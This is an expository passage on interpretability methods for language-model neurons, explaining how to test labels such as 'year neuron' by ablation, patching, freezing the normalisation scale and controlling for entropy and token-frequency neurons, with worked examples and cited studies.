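Functions like Swish have a negative range, which many earlier studies treated as zero. In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong et al. (2026) ablated only the negative values entering the activation function in a small group of neurons. The models got worse at predicting text, mainly at tokens that mark a sentence's grammatical structure, and small errors from individual layers added up through the network. This makes it more plausible that the "again" neuron's weak activations on words like "once" have a function, but it doesn't show that they do, because the experiment ablated the neurons together and didn't measure the effect on any one neuron's token set.

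## Testing the neuron by intervention

Calling something a year neuron implies that removing its contribution where it fires would make years less likely. Weights and activations make this claim plausible but don't test it. Gurnee and colleagues inferred the roles of their prediction and suppression neurons from weights and activations, and reported no ablation of them. Testing the claim requires changing the neuron's activation while the model runs. An investigator can ablate the neuron, replacing its activation with zero, an average or a value from another text, or clamp it, holding its activation at a chosen level.

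### Measuring the change

Let $p_S$ be the total probability that the model gives to the set $S$, here the years. The most useful measure is the log-odds of the whole set:

$$L_S = \ln\frac{p_S}{1-p_S}$$

A neuron that adds 1 to the logit of every year adds exactly 1 to $L_S$, however likely a year was before. It could raise the probability of a year by anywhere from a fraction of a percentage point to more than 20 points.

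The weights also predict how large the change should be. Replacing the activation $a$ with $a'$ directly changes the logit of token $t$ by $\Delta z_t = (a'-a)\,\ell_t/s$, where $\ell_t$ is the neuron's logit effect on that token and $s$ is the normalisation scale. The log-odds of the set then change by

$$\Delta L_S = \ln\sum_{t\in S}\frac{p_t}{p_S}\,e^{\Delta z_t}\;-\;\ln\sum_{t\notin S}\frac{p_t}{1-p_S}\,e^{\Delta z_t}$$

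The neuron from the start of the report has a logit effect of 1.5 on years, an activation of 4 and a scale of 6, so setting its activation to zero should lower the log-odds by 1. If the measured drop is only 0.2, the sign is right but the difference in size still needs explaining.

Both sums weight each token by its current probability, so the years that fit the context count most. A neuron that acts only on twentieth-century years would pass this test on histories of the Second World War and fail it on histories of Napoleon. The test should therefore use a range of texts in which different members of the set are likely.

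**Effects outside the set.** When years lose probability, other tokens must gain it. If years fall from 30% to 14% and the neuron has no direct effect on the other tokens, each of them still becomes about 1.23 times as likely. To find side effects beyond this increase, an investigator can rescale the probabilities outside the set to add up to one, both before and after the ablation, and compare the two distributions. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical.

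*GKnow* (2026), a study of gender in language models, shows why the rescaling matters. Ablating five neurons in OLMo left far fewer personal pronouns among the model's top ten next tokens and more unrelated tokens, such as verbs. The increase in unrelated tokens need not be a side effect, because a top-ten list always has ten entries and other tokens had to replace the pronouns.

A comparison within a single prompt avoids much of this difficulty. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studied a transformer that solves Sudoku puzzles, using 1,000 boards on which two different cells could each take only one digit. Mean-ablating the final-layer neuron or neurons tied to the cell the model was about to fill lowered the correct digit's logit by 11.4, while the logit for the other cell rose by only 0.66. Since both moves were equally valid on the same board, this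 difference is strong evidence that these neurons act on a specific move.

Measuring the loss shows whether the neuron improves the model's predictions, which is separate from whether it promotes years. As with the suppression neuron earlier, the same increase in the probability of a year can lower or raise the average loss, depending on whether it brings that probability closer to how often a year actually follows. The investigator should therefore report the loss separately for positions where a year follows and positions where one doesn't.

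The claim "this neuron promotes years" fails if ablating the neuron where it fires doesn't lower the log-odds of years. It also fails, or at least needs rewording, if ablating comparable neurons lowers them just as much, or if ablating this neuron lowers the log-odds of unrelated token sets by a similar amount. For a suppression neuron, ablation should raise the log-odds of the suppressed set. For a gated neuron, positions with positive and negative activations need separate tests, because averaging them could cancel a real effect.

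### Choosing the texts and the comparison neurons

The test should use fresh text, because the passages that suggested the label are likely to fit it. It should sample positions from the whole range of activations, not just the strongest. Including positions where the neuron doesn't fire shrinks the average effect. The hypothetical year neuron from earlier fires at about 2.3% of positions, so an average drop of 1 where it fires becomes 0.023 over all text.

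At positions where the neuron is silent, an investigator can clamp its activation at 0, 2, 4 and 8 and plot the log-odds of years at each level. For a neuron in the last feed-forward layer, the weights imply a nearly straight line. A curve suggests that later layers or the normalisation scale are responding. Very high values push the model into states that no real text produces, so a large effect at ten times the normal activation is weak evidence of what the neuron usually does.

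The comparison neurons should come from the same layer and be active at the same positions. Most importantly, they should match the year neuron in the length of the vector that ablation removes, which is the size of the activation times the length of the output weights. Most neurons picked at random are nearly inactive at any given position, so ablating them does almost nothing, and any active neuron seems unusual by comparison. If an investigator finds 99 matched neurons and ablating the year neuron lowers the log-odds of years more than ablating any of them, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 100.

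Published experiments often use weaker controls. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) disabled 5,228 neurons associated with grammatical categories, 1.1% of a 32-layer model's total. The predicted next word changed its grammatical category 41.2% of the time on average, compared with about 3.6% when the researchers disabled the same number of random neurons in each layer. This control matched only the number of neurons, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from the chosen neurons being more active or having larger weights.

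*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) looked for neurons whose removal makes a model collapse. To test whether weight size explained the effect, it also removed the same number of neurons with large weights, which made the model worse but did not cause complete collapse. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* used shuffled groups as a control, swapping neurons between its groups within each layer while keeping the size of every group and how often each neuron appeared. In a run on about 850,000 prompts, the real groups passed the study's causal tests on 9.9% of prompts and the shuffled groups passed on 2.9%, so the right baseline for an ablation is not always zero.

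### Zero, the mean or a value from another text

Zero ablation removes everything that a neuron adds. Mean ablation removes only the difference from its usual contribution. Resampled ablation inserts the activation from another text, so the neuron takes a value it really produces, though perhaps in the wrong context. For a neuron that is usually silent, the average is close to zero and the choice makes little difference. For a neuron that is always active, it can reverse the conclusion. In this example, both neurons have the same output weights and the same activation before a year:

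| Neuron | Activation before a year | Average activation | Change in log-odds, zero ablation | Change in log-odds, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually silent | 4 | 0.1 | −1.00 | −0.98 |
| Always active | 4 | 3.6 | −1.00 | −0.10 |

Both results for the second neuron are correct. The neuron raises the log-odds of years by about 1 almost everywhere, like a fixed bias in favour of years. Only the mean ablation shows that it barely responds to the context.

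Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, on multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the logit gap between the correct and incorrect answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The result also held on new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with their activations from other capital questions, the gap hardly changed. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, with a typical deviation of 0.12 around a typical size of 2.53. The model needed this nearly constant signal, but there was no sign that the neurons carried information about any particular city.

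The result also depends on where the resampled values come from. If an investigator takes a year neuron's activation from another sentence that is about to mention a year, the neuron will look useless, because it was promoting years in both sentences. This replacement tests whether the neuron distinguishes between contexts that call for years, which isn't part of its label. To test whether the neuron responds to such contexts at all, the investigator can take the values from ordinary text.

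Zero ablation can also disturb the final normalisation. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found cases where zeroing an attention head in the last layer of Pythia-160M raised the logit of the correct token, even though the head's direct effect on that token was positive. They recommend either freezing the normalisation scale during ablation or avoiding zero ablation. Freezing the scale also helps distinguish an effect on a set of tokens from a general change in confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) studied such changes by mean-ablating single neurons.

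A sensible default is mean ablation with the scale frozen, repeated with zero ablation and with values resampled from ordinary text. If the three results differ, the first thing to check is the neuron's average activation.

### The " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large

In 2023, two researchers at a 48-hour hackathon investigated how GPT-2 chooses between "a" and "an". The choice depends on the word after the article, which the model has to anticipate because it produces one token at a time. The researchers had trouble finding any prompt for which GPT-2 Small's top prediction was " an" (the token includes the space), so they switched to GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers.

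The prompt that worked describes climbing a pear tree and picking a pear, then continues "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". GPT-2 Large gave " an" a probability of 64%. Without the opening sentence, it gave continuations such as "picked up" a higher probability. Changing "apple" to "lemon" made it predict " a" instead.

The researchers first used the logit lens on the apple prompt, plotting the logit of " an" minus the logit of " a" after each layer. The difference jumped after the feed-forward layer in layer 31. They then turned to activation patching, copying activations from the apple run into the lemon run. If $d$ is the logit difference between " an" and " a", the share that a patch recovers is

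$$r = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{lemon}}}{d_{\text{apple}} - d_{\text{lemon}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the full preference for " an". Two feed-forward layers had clearly higher values than the rest: layer 0, which matters for almost everything GPT-2 does, and layer 31.

Patching the neurons of layer 31 one at a time showed that, in this example, neuron 892 alone recovered 50% of the difference, about the same as patching the whole layer (49%). The other 5,119 neurons could still have been active, with some pushing towards " an" and others towards " a" by similar amounts. The remaining 50% doesn't have to come from one other component, because later layers respond to each patch and the shares from separate patches therefore needn't add up to 100%.

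The researchers next looked at other text. In an online collection of top-activating texts, the neuron fired most strongly just before " an". Because such collections show only the top 20 examples, the researchers also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The trend was somewhat noisy, but " an" was the model's top prediction more often when the neuron's activation was higher, and always at the highest activations.

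GPT-2 Large made " an" its top prediction only 1,500 times in this text, although the token occurred 12,000 times. The researchers concluded that the model systematically underpredicts " an". The counts don't quite establish this, because a well-calibrated model can give " an" a 30% chance at many positions and never rank it first if " a" is more likely at each of them.

The neuron's weights are consistent with this explanation. Its output weights had a much higher dot product with the vector for " an" than with the vectors for most other tokens, and the few other outliers included "An" and " An". Neuron 892 also had a far higher dot product with " an" than any other neuron in the model. Some other neurons still had fairly high dot products with " an", which may explain part of the noise, since the model could sometimes predict " an" without much contribution from neuron 892.

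The researchers then searched all tokens for others with one dominant neuron, ranking them by the gap between the highest and second-highest neuron dot products. They found neuron 1921 in layer 28, which seemed specific to " though". But its activation on the 10 million tokens did not reliably indicate whether the model predicted " though", because the neuron also promoted " however" and the researchers counted every prediction of " however" as a miss in their plot. Their token set was too narrow, and a test based on the log-odds of both words together would have avoided this problem.

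They repaired the search by requiring that the neuron stand out among all neurons for the token and that the token stand out among all tokens for the neuron. Neuron 4142 in layer 33, paired with "i", scored highest. In each of the top five pairs, the neuron's activation correlated strongly with the model predicting the token. The search gives clean examples, but by design it excludes any neuron that acts on a larger set of tokens.

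### What one pair of prompts can show

In the patching experiment, restoring neuron 892's activation moved GPT-2 Large about halfway from " a" to " an" on this pair of prompts. This is causal evidence, which a list of top-activating texts cannot provide. But the experiment covers one sentence, and it tests only whether the neuron's activation is enough to shift the prediction towards " an". Removing the neuron from the apple prompt would test whether the model needs it there. The evidence about " an" in general comes from the 10 million tokens and is correlational.

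The logit difference also doesn't show how the neuron works. The same result could come from a neuron that raises " an", lowers " a", or triggers a later neuron to do either. The researchers noted this and relied on the output weights to decide between the explanations. Recording the two logits separately would also help. Yavuz did this with questions that need two steps, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question, whose answer is Simba, usually made the models answer Simba to the full question. It raised the logit of the intermediate answer by a median of 4.1 and lowered that of the final answer by 3.7.

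Copying activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed 85% to 92% of the models' preference for the right answer, with wide variation between questions. Part of the original effect therefore came from disrupting the models, not from anything specific to Simba. For the " an" neuron, the equivalent control would be a patch from an unrelated sentence where the next word is neither " a" nor " an". If that patch also moved the lemon prompt towards " an", the shift seen with the original patch would have little to do with the apple.

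### Why a real effect can look small

A model may have several neurons that promote the same set, and then removing one may barely change the output. How much this matters depends on the measure. Suppose three neurons in the last layer each add 2 to the logits of years, and the log-odds of a year would be −1 without them:

| Neurons left | Log-odds of a year | Probability of a year |
|---|---|---|
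| 3 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 95.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 0 | −1 | 27% |

Removing the first neuron lowers the probability of a year by only 4 percentage points and leaves a year as the likely next token, so a test based on probability or on the top prediction would show almost no effect. Each removal lowers the log-odds by 2. Measuring log-odds therefore solves the problem for neurons in the last layer, but not for earlier ones, because later layers can respond to the combined signal in ways that hide the loss of one neuron's contribution.

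*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* describes six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Each is in a different layer, between layers 2 and 14. The researchers disabled nearly all other feed-forward neurons in those six layers and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. It was 0.06 with all six neurons in place, between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one removed, and 4.56 with all six removed. Testing the neurons one at a time would have made each look irrelevant. This doesn't hold for every group. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

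Later components can also change their behaviour when an earlier one is removed. Rushing and Nanda call this self-repair and define it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated component's direct effect. If a component contributed 0.5 to that logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. They measured self-repair for individual attention heads on up to a million tokens of ordinary text and found it in the later layers of several model families. It was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the original effect. Changes in the normalisation scale alone offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, which they treat as a rough estimate.

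Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to single neurons in the last feed-forward layer. These neurons had been lowering the correct token's logit, and they lowered it less once the head was ablated. Suppose a prediction neuron in layer 20 adds 1 to the logits of years, and a suppression neuron in layer 23 responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the prediction neuron also stops the suppression neuron from firing, so the logits fall by only 0.3. In the heads they examined, a few neurons often accounted for much of the repair, but these neurons changed with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest that these may be the suppression neurons that Gurnee and colleagues described. That would explain why they change with the prompt, since each would act only on its own set of tokens.

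This link is speculative because Rushing and Nanda removed attention heads. Removing a single feed-forward neuron is usually a much smaller change and may cause less repair or none. An investigator can measure the repair for a particular neuron by comparing two ablation runs, one normal and one with all later components frozen at their original outputs. The normal run gives the total effect and the frozen run gives the direct effect. For a neuron in the last feed-forward layer, the two effects can differ only through the normalisation scale.

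Depth also affected the results in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which deleted sparse autoencoder features that respond to a single word and its variants. The word's logit fell significantly in 178 of the 208 layers tested. Deletions in early layers worked mainly by disrupting later layers, while deletions in late layers changed the output directly. With one family of autoencoders, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank at least 96% of the time. These features are learned directions rather than neurons, but the results suggest that even a component tied to one word can be easy to replace.

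### Why a large direct effect can mislead

The opposite error is to trust a large direct effect that later layers cancel. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found an example in a four-layer transformer. One attention head in the first layer writes a vector to the residual stream, and six of the eight heads in the third layer then remove about 90.7% of it. To measure how much of a vector $b$ remains in a stream $a$, they used the ratio

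$$\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

which is 1 when all of it is there and 0 when none is. The ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer's attention heads, then fell to 0.12. When the researchers hid the first head's output from the heads that erase it, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure was a response to that output.

Direct logit attribution, the calculation behind a neuron's logit effect, does not account for any of this. The researchers chose tokens that the first head appeared to promote, including " bottom", " State" and " Church", and wrote prompts for which each was the model's top prediction. One prompt, about something in a cupboard, ended "either on the top or on the", and the model slightly preferred " bottom" to " top". According to direct logit attribution, the head contributed to this preference. But when the researchers replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated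 texts, its apparent contribution stayed the same, so it did not depend on the prompt. The apparent contributions of four other heads changed sharply under the same test, as expected if those heads were using the prompt.

Researchers can make the same mistake with a feed-forward neuron, particularly in the first half of the network. Its output weights are fixed, so if it is active almost everywhere, it will have a steady direct effect on its token set whether or not those tokens fit the text. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and using activation patching alongside direct logit attribution. Their evidence comes from one head in one small model, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

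A neuron can have a large direct effect but a small total effect because of either erasure or self-repair. In erasure, later layers cancel the neuron's output in the normal run, so the neuron contributes little to the prediction. In self-repair, the neuron's output survives to the end and contributes to the prediction, and other components take over only after the neuron is ablated. The investigator can distinguish the two by checking the unmodified run for later components that write in the direction opposite to the neuron's output weights, then removing the neuron's output from those components' input to see whether they stop doing so.

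### Ablations of universal neurons and suppression groups

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) used a method from Gurnee and colleagues to choose which neurons to ablate. They compared five existing GPT-2 Small models at three points in training and counted a neuron as universal if its activations over five million tokens closely tracked those of a neuron in another model. About 5% of neurons qualified. Zeroing all of them together raised the loss and changed the predictions substantially, while removing non-universal neurons made little difference.

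The size of the comparison group is unclear. The paper describes removing "all non-universal neurons", which would be about 94% of the model's feed-forward neurons. It is hard to believe that removing so many would barely affect GPT-2 Small.

The experiment doesn't isolate prediction and suppression neurons. The team selected universal neurons by their activations alone, so the group also includes neurons with entirely different roles. Intervening on universal neurons in the first layer did by far the most damage, whereas prediction and suppression neurons are mostly in the second half of the network. The team also measured only the overall loss and the KL divergence across the whole vocabulary. A large change in either shows that the neurons matter, but not that removing a year neuron makes years less likely.

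Avrahamy and colleagues tested part of the claim by removing token groups from neurons' output weights, but they examined what the model generated from the altered weights, not its predictions on ordinary text. The closest test of suppression is in the Llama-3.1-8B study of neuron groups. One group consists of two neurons in layer 29, near the end of the network, that suppress the word "fraction" and its forms. After the words "we could conceivably give", the model gave "fractions" a probability of 21%. With the two neurons set to zero, this rose to 74%, as expected if they suppress the word. The odds increased almost elevenfold, or by about 2.4 in log-odds. The researchers report that the group consistently lowers the probability of "fraction" across its prompts. However, they found the group by looking for neurons that influence the same predictions, not by starting from the shape of the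 neurons' logit effects. The result therefore confirms that a pair of late neurons can suppress a word, but doesn't show how often a neuron with high kurtosis and negative skew would pass the same test.

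## Telling an effect on a token set from a change in confidence

Ablating a neuron can make year tokens more likely even if the neuron has no specific effect on years. Some neurons in late layers change the probability of almost every token, including years. Entropy neurons make the whole prediction more or less confident by changing its entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the vocabulary. Token-frequency neurons shift probability between common and rare tokens. An investigator needs to rule out both kinds of effect before concluding that a neuron suppresses years.

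### How a neuron can shrink every logit

The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a scale $s$ that grows with the stream's length, so a neuron can change the prediction even if its output vector doesn't align with any token's unembedding vector. If the neuron adds a long vector in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero, $s$ grows and all the logits shrink by the same factor.

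Suppose the stream has length 100 and the neuron adds a vector of length 173 at right angles to it. The new length is $\sqrt{100^2 + 173^2} \approx 200$, so the scale doubles and every logit halves. With only three tokens, the result is:

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1987" | 4 | 86.7% | 2 | 66.5% |
| "the" | 2 | 11.7% | 1 | 24.5% |
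| "March" | 0 | 1.6% | 0 | 9.0% |

The tokens stay in the same order, but their probabilities become more even, and the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83. In GPT-2 the order can change slightly, because the normalisation's learned offsets add a different fixed amount to each logit after the division.

In this example the log-odds of "1987" fall by 1.2, but they would have risen by 1.8 if the year had been the third most likely token. A neuron that suppresses years lowers their log-odds in both cases. An investigator who tests only positions where a year is the most likely token can't tell such a neuron from one that changes the model's confidence.

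### The discovery in GPT-2 medium

Gurnee and colleagues found their first entropy neuron by looking at neurons with very large weights. Training penalises large weights, so such a neuron should do something useful enough to outweigh the penalty. Most of the neurons on their list were uninteresting and fired at the start of a text. The fifteenth was neuron 23.945, the last-layer neuron mentioned earlier whose logit effect has the lowest variance in the model.

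Researchers held the activation of neuron 23.945 at a series of fixed values and did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Raising the activation of 23.945 greatly increased the normalisation scale and raised the entropy, but barely changed the rank of the true next token. The loss rose if the model had been underconfident and fell if it had been overconfident.

Neuron 22.2882, one layer earlier, has output weights that point in nearly the opposite direction, with a cosine of −0.886. Raising its activation lowered both the scale and the entropy. Adding a vector can shorten the stream only if the stream already has a component in the opposite direction. In the example above, the stream has a component of 173 along the entropy neuron's direction. If a second neuron adds −100 in that direction, the component falls to 73 and the stream's length drops from 200 to about 124.

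In some cases, raising the entropy neuron's activation lowered the entropy. The same arithmetic may explain this, because the entropy would fall wherever the stream's component in that direction was negative. Gurnee and colleagues concluded only that the mechanism might be more complicated. They also cautioned that fixing an activation by hand doesn't show that the model uses the neuron to manage uncertainty on ordinary text.

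### Freezing the scale

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues took up that question in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, which covers seven models of up to 7 billion parameters. They mean-ablated neurons in the last layer in two ways, first letting the model recompute the normalisation scale and then holding the scale at its original value. The first version gives a neuron's total effect (TE), and the second gives what they call its direct effect (DE). Both are averages of the absolute change in loss. The share of the effect that depends on the scale is then

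$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{DE}}{\mathrm{TE}}$$

If ablating a neuron changes the loss by 0.10 on average, but by only 0.02 with the scale frozen, this share is 80%.

"Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models" compares six entropy neurons with 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small on 25,600 tokens of web text. Freezing the normalization scale removed much of the entropy neurons' effect but made no significant difference for the random neurons. It removed around 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. In the Pythia models and Gemma 2B, most of the effect remains when the scale is frozen, so a neuron can change the scale and also act on the logits directly.

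Stolfo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to sort the directions of the residual stream by how strongly the unembedding matrix amplifies them. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 directions have almost no effect on the logits. The researchers call these directions an effective null space, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into it. It is surprising that the model leaves any directions nearly unused when it has only 768 for 50,257 tokens. Dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training, may contribute. A version of Pythia-160M trained with dropout had a more pronounced null space than one trained without it.

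Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the mechanism by replacing every normalisation scale in GPT-2 with a constant, one at a time, and fine-tuning the model until it worked nearly as well as before. Ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons changed the loss in the original GPT-2 medium but had no effect in the converted model. This is strong evidence that these neurons act through the scale, although ordinary fine-tuning also weakened them. The converted model was overconfident, and its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The researchers suspect that disabling the entropy neurons is only part of the reason.

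These studies define "direct effect" differently. Baroni and colleagues subtract a component's output from the final stream and recompute the scale, while Stolfo and colleagues do not recompute it. For attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an estimate that kept the scale fixed differed from Baroni and colleagues' measure by 49% of the average effect. Some of that gap may not affect the prediction, because the comparison used the correct token's raw logit, and shifting every token's logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged.

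### Small logit changes between leading candidates

A neuron whose logit effect has low variance can still promote or suppress particular tokens. Suppose a neuron raises the logit of "cup" by 0.5, lowers that of "glass" by 0.5 and doesn't change those of 50,000 other tokens. The variance of its logit effect is only 0.00001. But after "She poured the milk into the", where both words are likely, it multiplies the odds of "cup" against "glass" by 2.7.

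Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, found this pattern in ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. Xu kept the scale frozen, took the 5% of directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least, and replaced the final stream's component along them with its average. The logits moved less than they did after random changes of the same length, but the predicted probabilities changed several times as much on average. The most likely token changed in 25% to 48% of texts, compared with 10% to 29% for the random changes. This happens because the leading candidates differ from each other along these directions much more than tokens in general do.

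Xu replaced everything in those directions at once, so the experiment doesn't show that single entropy neurons raise some candidates relative to others. It does show that changes in the "null space" can affect the model's output. An investigator should therefore measure what a neuron does to the probabilities with the scale frozen, rather than infer it from the variance of the logit effect.

### Token-frequency neurons

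If a model has no useful context, its best guess is to predict each token as often as it occurs in text generally. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia-410M's less confident predictions are closer to this frequency distribution. They then looked for neurons that move the prediction towards or away from it. An ideal token-frequency neuron has a logit effect proportional to the logarithm of each token's frequency, after subtracting the average:

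$$\ell_t = b\,v_t, \qquad v_t = \ln f_t - \frac{1}{V}\sum_u \ln f_u$$

Here $f_t$ is the frequency of token $t$, $V$ is the vocabulary size and $b$ is a constant. To test a neuron, the researchers ablated it and then restored the part of the logits that lies along $v$. If $z$ is the vector of original logits and $z'$ the vector after ablation, the corrected logits are

$$\tilde z = z' + \frac{(z - z')\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

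This correction completely undoes the effect of ablating an ideal token-frequency neuron when the scale is frozen. The researchers found neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1B for which it removed about 60% of the ablation's effect on the loss.

The sign of $b$ doesn't show whether a neuron moves the prediction toward or away from the frequency distribution. When neuron 23.417 in Pythia-410M fires, it brings the prediction closer to that distribution, even though it lowers common tokens and raises rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the model, which on average predicts common tokens more often than they occur. For example, if common tokens make up 60% of the text and the model gives them 90% of the probability, lowering their share brings it closer to 60%.

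A token-frequency neuron is easy to mistake for a partition neuron, because it raises one large part of the vocabulary and lowers the other. If token frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the $n$th most common token is $1/n$ times as frequent as the most common one, 37% of tokens have an above-average log frequency and 63% have a below-average one. The distribution of log frequencies then has a skew of 2 and a kurtosis of 9, close to the lenient cutoff of 10. With a negative $b$, the skew is −2 and "the", "and" and the comma are at the bottom of the list, so the neuron looks like a moderately strong suppression neuron for function words and punctuation. Real vocabularies follow Zipf's law only roughly, so the exact values will differ.

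Frequency can also make an unrelated label fit. In this invented example, 80% of the tokens with a leading space are common, compared with 40% of the tokens without one. The table gives the average logit effect of two neurons on each group:

| Tokens | Frequency neuron, leading space | Frequency neuron, no space | Leading-space neuron, leading space | Leading-space neuron, no space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
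| Common | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Rare | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| All | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In the bottom row, the frequency neuron seems to promote tokens with a leading space. When we compare tokens of similar frequency, the difference between tokens with and without a leading space disappears for the frequency neuron but remains for the leading-space neuron.

### Testing a supposed suppression neuron

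The frequency check can start from the weights, by comparing the neuron's logit effects with token frequencies as described earlier. The squared correlation between the logit effects and the log frequencies is the share of the variance in the logit effects that frequency explains, so a correlation of 0.8 means frequency explains 64%. For a neuron that acts equally on 300 year tokens out of 50,000, the correlation is only about 0.08 even if years are one standard deviation more common than the average token. If the correlation is high, the investigator can subtract the part of the logit effects that frequency predicts and score the label again on the remainder.

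Next, the investigator ablates the neuron and measures the log-odds of the set in three ways: with the scale recomputed, with the scale frozen, and with both the scale and the frequency component held fixed. Invented results for a set of years might look like this:

| Neuron removed | Scale recomputed | Scale frozen | Frequency also held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppresses years | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
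| Entropy neuron, year is the favourite | +1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy neuron, year is unlikely | −1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowers all common tokens | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |

Only the first neuron counts as one that promotes or suppresses a token set. Real neurons often give mixed results, in which case the last column is the best estimate of the effect on the set itself. If the neuron is not in the last layer, the investigator also needs to freeze the later components. Otherwise, all three numbers will include those components' responses.

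Measuring changes in loss can't replace this test. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, ranked last-layer neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia models by how much mean-ablating each one changed the loss on rare tokens. About 1% of the neurons stood out, and no such group appeared for common tokens. They call these rare-token neurons, but an entropy neuron could also rank high on this measure. Halving the logits in the first example changes the loss by 1.7 if the next token is the unlikely "March" and by 0.26 if it is "1987". Rare tokens are usually unlikely, so a general change in confidence affects their loss most. Repeating the ablations with the scale frozen would show how many of these neurons act on rare tokens specifically.

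### Entropy neurons in repeated text

Repeated text makes a language model very confident. If "Mr. Smith" appears early in a text and "Mr." comes up again, attention heads called induction heads find the earlier "Mr." and promote the token that followed it. Stolfo and colleagues used repetition to study what entropy neurons do in practice. They ran GPT-2 Small on 200-token inputs, each made of a 100-token passage of web text followed by a copy of itself. During the copy, loss and entropy dropped, and the average activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

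Neuron 11.2378 was the strongest of them. Preventing its activation from rising above its average on the first copy lowered the entropy during the repeat by up to 70%, so the neuron had been keeping the model from becoming too confident. In natural text with a repeated six-token phrase, the same kind of intervention lowered the entropy by up to 20%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents large losses when it is confidently wrong. In one example, the model was almost sure that "Mes" would continue as "otherapy", and the neuron reduced the loss from this mistake.

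Stolfo and colleagues then traced the activation back to the induction heads. They switched off heads by making them attend only to the first token of the text. Switching off the most important induction head, in layer 5, lowered the neuron's average activation during the repeat from about 9 to about 4. Switching off either of two other induction heads alone made little difference, but switching off all three lowered the activation further.

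In another test, they replaced the layer-5 head's output with its average over many repeated passages. This erased what the head had copied from the particular text, yet the activation fell only to about 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond mostly to a general signal that text is repeating. That signal probably doesn't come directly from the head, because the neuron's largest direct inputs were from an attention head in the last layer and feed-forward layers 8 to 10, while the induction heads' direct contributions were often negative.

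An investigator could mistake this neuron for one that suppresses names, because it fires when a name is about to repeat and makes that name less likely. But it would also make a repeated date or line of code less likely, and the effect should mostly disappear when the scale is frozen. Prompts built from several similar examples could lead to the same mistake, because they also contain a lot of repetition.

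Token-frequency neurons also respond to repetition, and their effect on confidence can reverse when text repeats. Neuron 23.417 makes Pythia-410M less confident on ordinary text but more confident during a repeat, where limiting the neuron's activation raised the next-token entropy.

### Newer models

*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) looked for entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and three smaller models. The prompts state something false and then repeat the start of the sentence, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Mean-ablating the entropy neurons changed Phi-1.5's answer from "English" to "Japanese". The paper concludes that these neurons suppress copying from the context.

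The evidence for this is modest. In Llama-3-8B, the ablation changed the source of the answer on only 0.5% of prompts. Among answers that had matched neither the context nor the model's own knowledge, 6.2% switched to copying from the context, compared with 0.2% when random neurons were ablated. But among answers that had come from the model's own knowledge, the rates were 0.5% and 0.9%. In Mistral-7B the pattern was reversed.

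At least in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, a change in the normalisation scale can't have caused these switches. The final normalisation in both models has no offsets, so changing its scale divides every logit by the same number and doesn't change which one is highest. The researchers always took the most likely token, so their output would have stayed the same. The neurons must have shifted the leading candidates directly, which Xu's results make plausible.

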